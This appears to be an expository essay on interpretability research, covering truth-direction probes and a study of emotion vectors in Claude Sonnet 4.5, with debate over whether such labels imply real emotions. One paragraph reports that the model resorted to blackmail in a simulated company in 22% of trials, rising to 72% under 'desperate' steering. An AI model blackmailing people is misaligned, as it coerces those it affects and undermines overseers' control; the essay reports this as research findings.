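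*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, where simple probes can identify them. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a probe that works on familiar sentences may fail on the same facts in unfamiliar wording. Both findings could hold, since a direction might be consistent across several tasks and still depend on how their sentences are written.

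Marks and Tegmark also steered the model by changing its activity along the direction while it processed a statement. This strongly affected whether the model then called the statement true or false, so the rest of the network uses this direction or something close to it. But the result doesn't rule out that the direction stands for common belief rather than truth. A model that classified statements by what people generally accept would also call more of them true if someone strengthened the feature it used.

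A model's training history also doesn't show that the direction represents truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* observes that models learn largely by imitating human text, so its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted belief and objective truth. Training on raters' approval could produce the same overlap. To separate the two, researchers would need many popular errors and many unpopular facts, in varied wording, and a model whose training data included the correct answers. "Truth" would be the better label if the facts scored higher along the direction than the errors. If the errors scored higher, a probe that people trusted as a lie detector would classify common misconceptions as true.

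### What the label "afraid" supports

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of emotion-related features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "afraid". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result for each word was an emotion vector.

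Tests of the vectors' inputs showed that they respond to what a message means and not only to emotional vocabulary. The vector for "afraid" matched the model's activity when a user reported that somebody was breaking into their home and their phone was nearly dead, though the message named no emotion. In another test, users said how many milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, they had just taken. Activity along the emotion vectors changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the wording barely changed.

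They also affected what the model did. The vector for "afraid" made tokens such as "panic" and "terror" more likely. In another experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to calculate a preference score for each activity. Adding the vector for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The original scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that in the same study, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials set in a simulated company. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers turned up "desperate" and turned down "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

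Other researchers have found similar effects in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models it tested. Five had been trained only to predict text, so at least in small models, such features don't depend on later training as an assistant. The measured effects ranged from 17 in one model to 7,591 in another, mostly because the models differed in how evenly their activity was spread over the available directions, so the range doesn't show that some models represent emotions hundreds of times more strongly. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* describes a study by Wang and colleagues that traced the parts of a network that produce emotional language.

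Researchers can therefore use the label "afraid" to predict which texts will activate the vector and what will happen when they turn it up, but the label doesn't imply that the model is afraid. In the break-in example, the frightened person was the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current stretch of text, rather than continuously tracking the emotional state of any one person or character, including the assistant that the model plays. The model can use its earlier activity to infer how a character feels, but the researchers found no lasting state that would count as the assistant's own mood.

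A plausible account of how the state arose in training supports the same reading. Frightened people write differently from calm ones, so a state that tracks fear helps a model predict what comes next, whether the fear belongs to a witness or to a character in a novel. On Millikan's rule, the state would represent something like "fear is at work in this passage". The researchers say the same method could find vectors for physical soreness or hunger. A model could have a hunger vector because it helps the model write about hungry people, so finding one would not show that the model needed food.

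Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", by which they mean that these internal representations produce behaviour like that of a person with the emotion. They deny that this implies any feeling. Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional" is too strong. Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the model's vectors only alter what it writes, as any other feature of the context would, because its computation has the same structure for every token.

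The last step of that argument is too quick, because although a language model's structure is fixed, its internal activity changes how much weight it gives to each earlier word. Turning up the model's representation of "afraid" might make it give more weight to threatening parts of a message, and researchers could measure whether it does. Until someone finds a sustained change of this sort, Goldenberg and Gross are right that the evidence shows a representation of fear but not a process that works like fear.

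They also doubt that an emotion is one uniform thing, even in people. They cite an analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies in which categories such as fear didn't correspond to consistent activity in particular regions. So a consistent vector for fear looks to them like a learned meaning, not an emotion. If they are right, FEAR may be one of Segal's motleys, a mixed group held together by how people think and talk. A model could still represent it with a single direction, just as people use a single word for it.

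The researchers' method for finding the vectors couldn't have shown whether fear is one kind of state or several. They started from a list of English words and looked for one vector per word, so they were bound to get a single vector for "afraid" either way. They could test this by finding features in the model's activity without using emotion words, then checking whether fear of a burglar and fear of a job interview activate the same features and change the model's behaviour in the same way.
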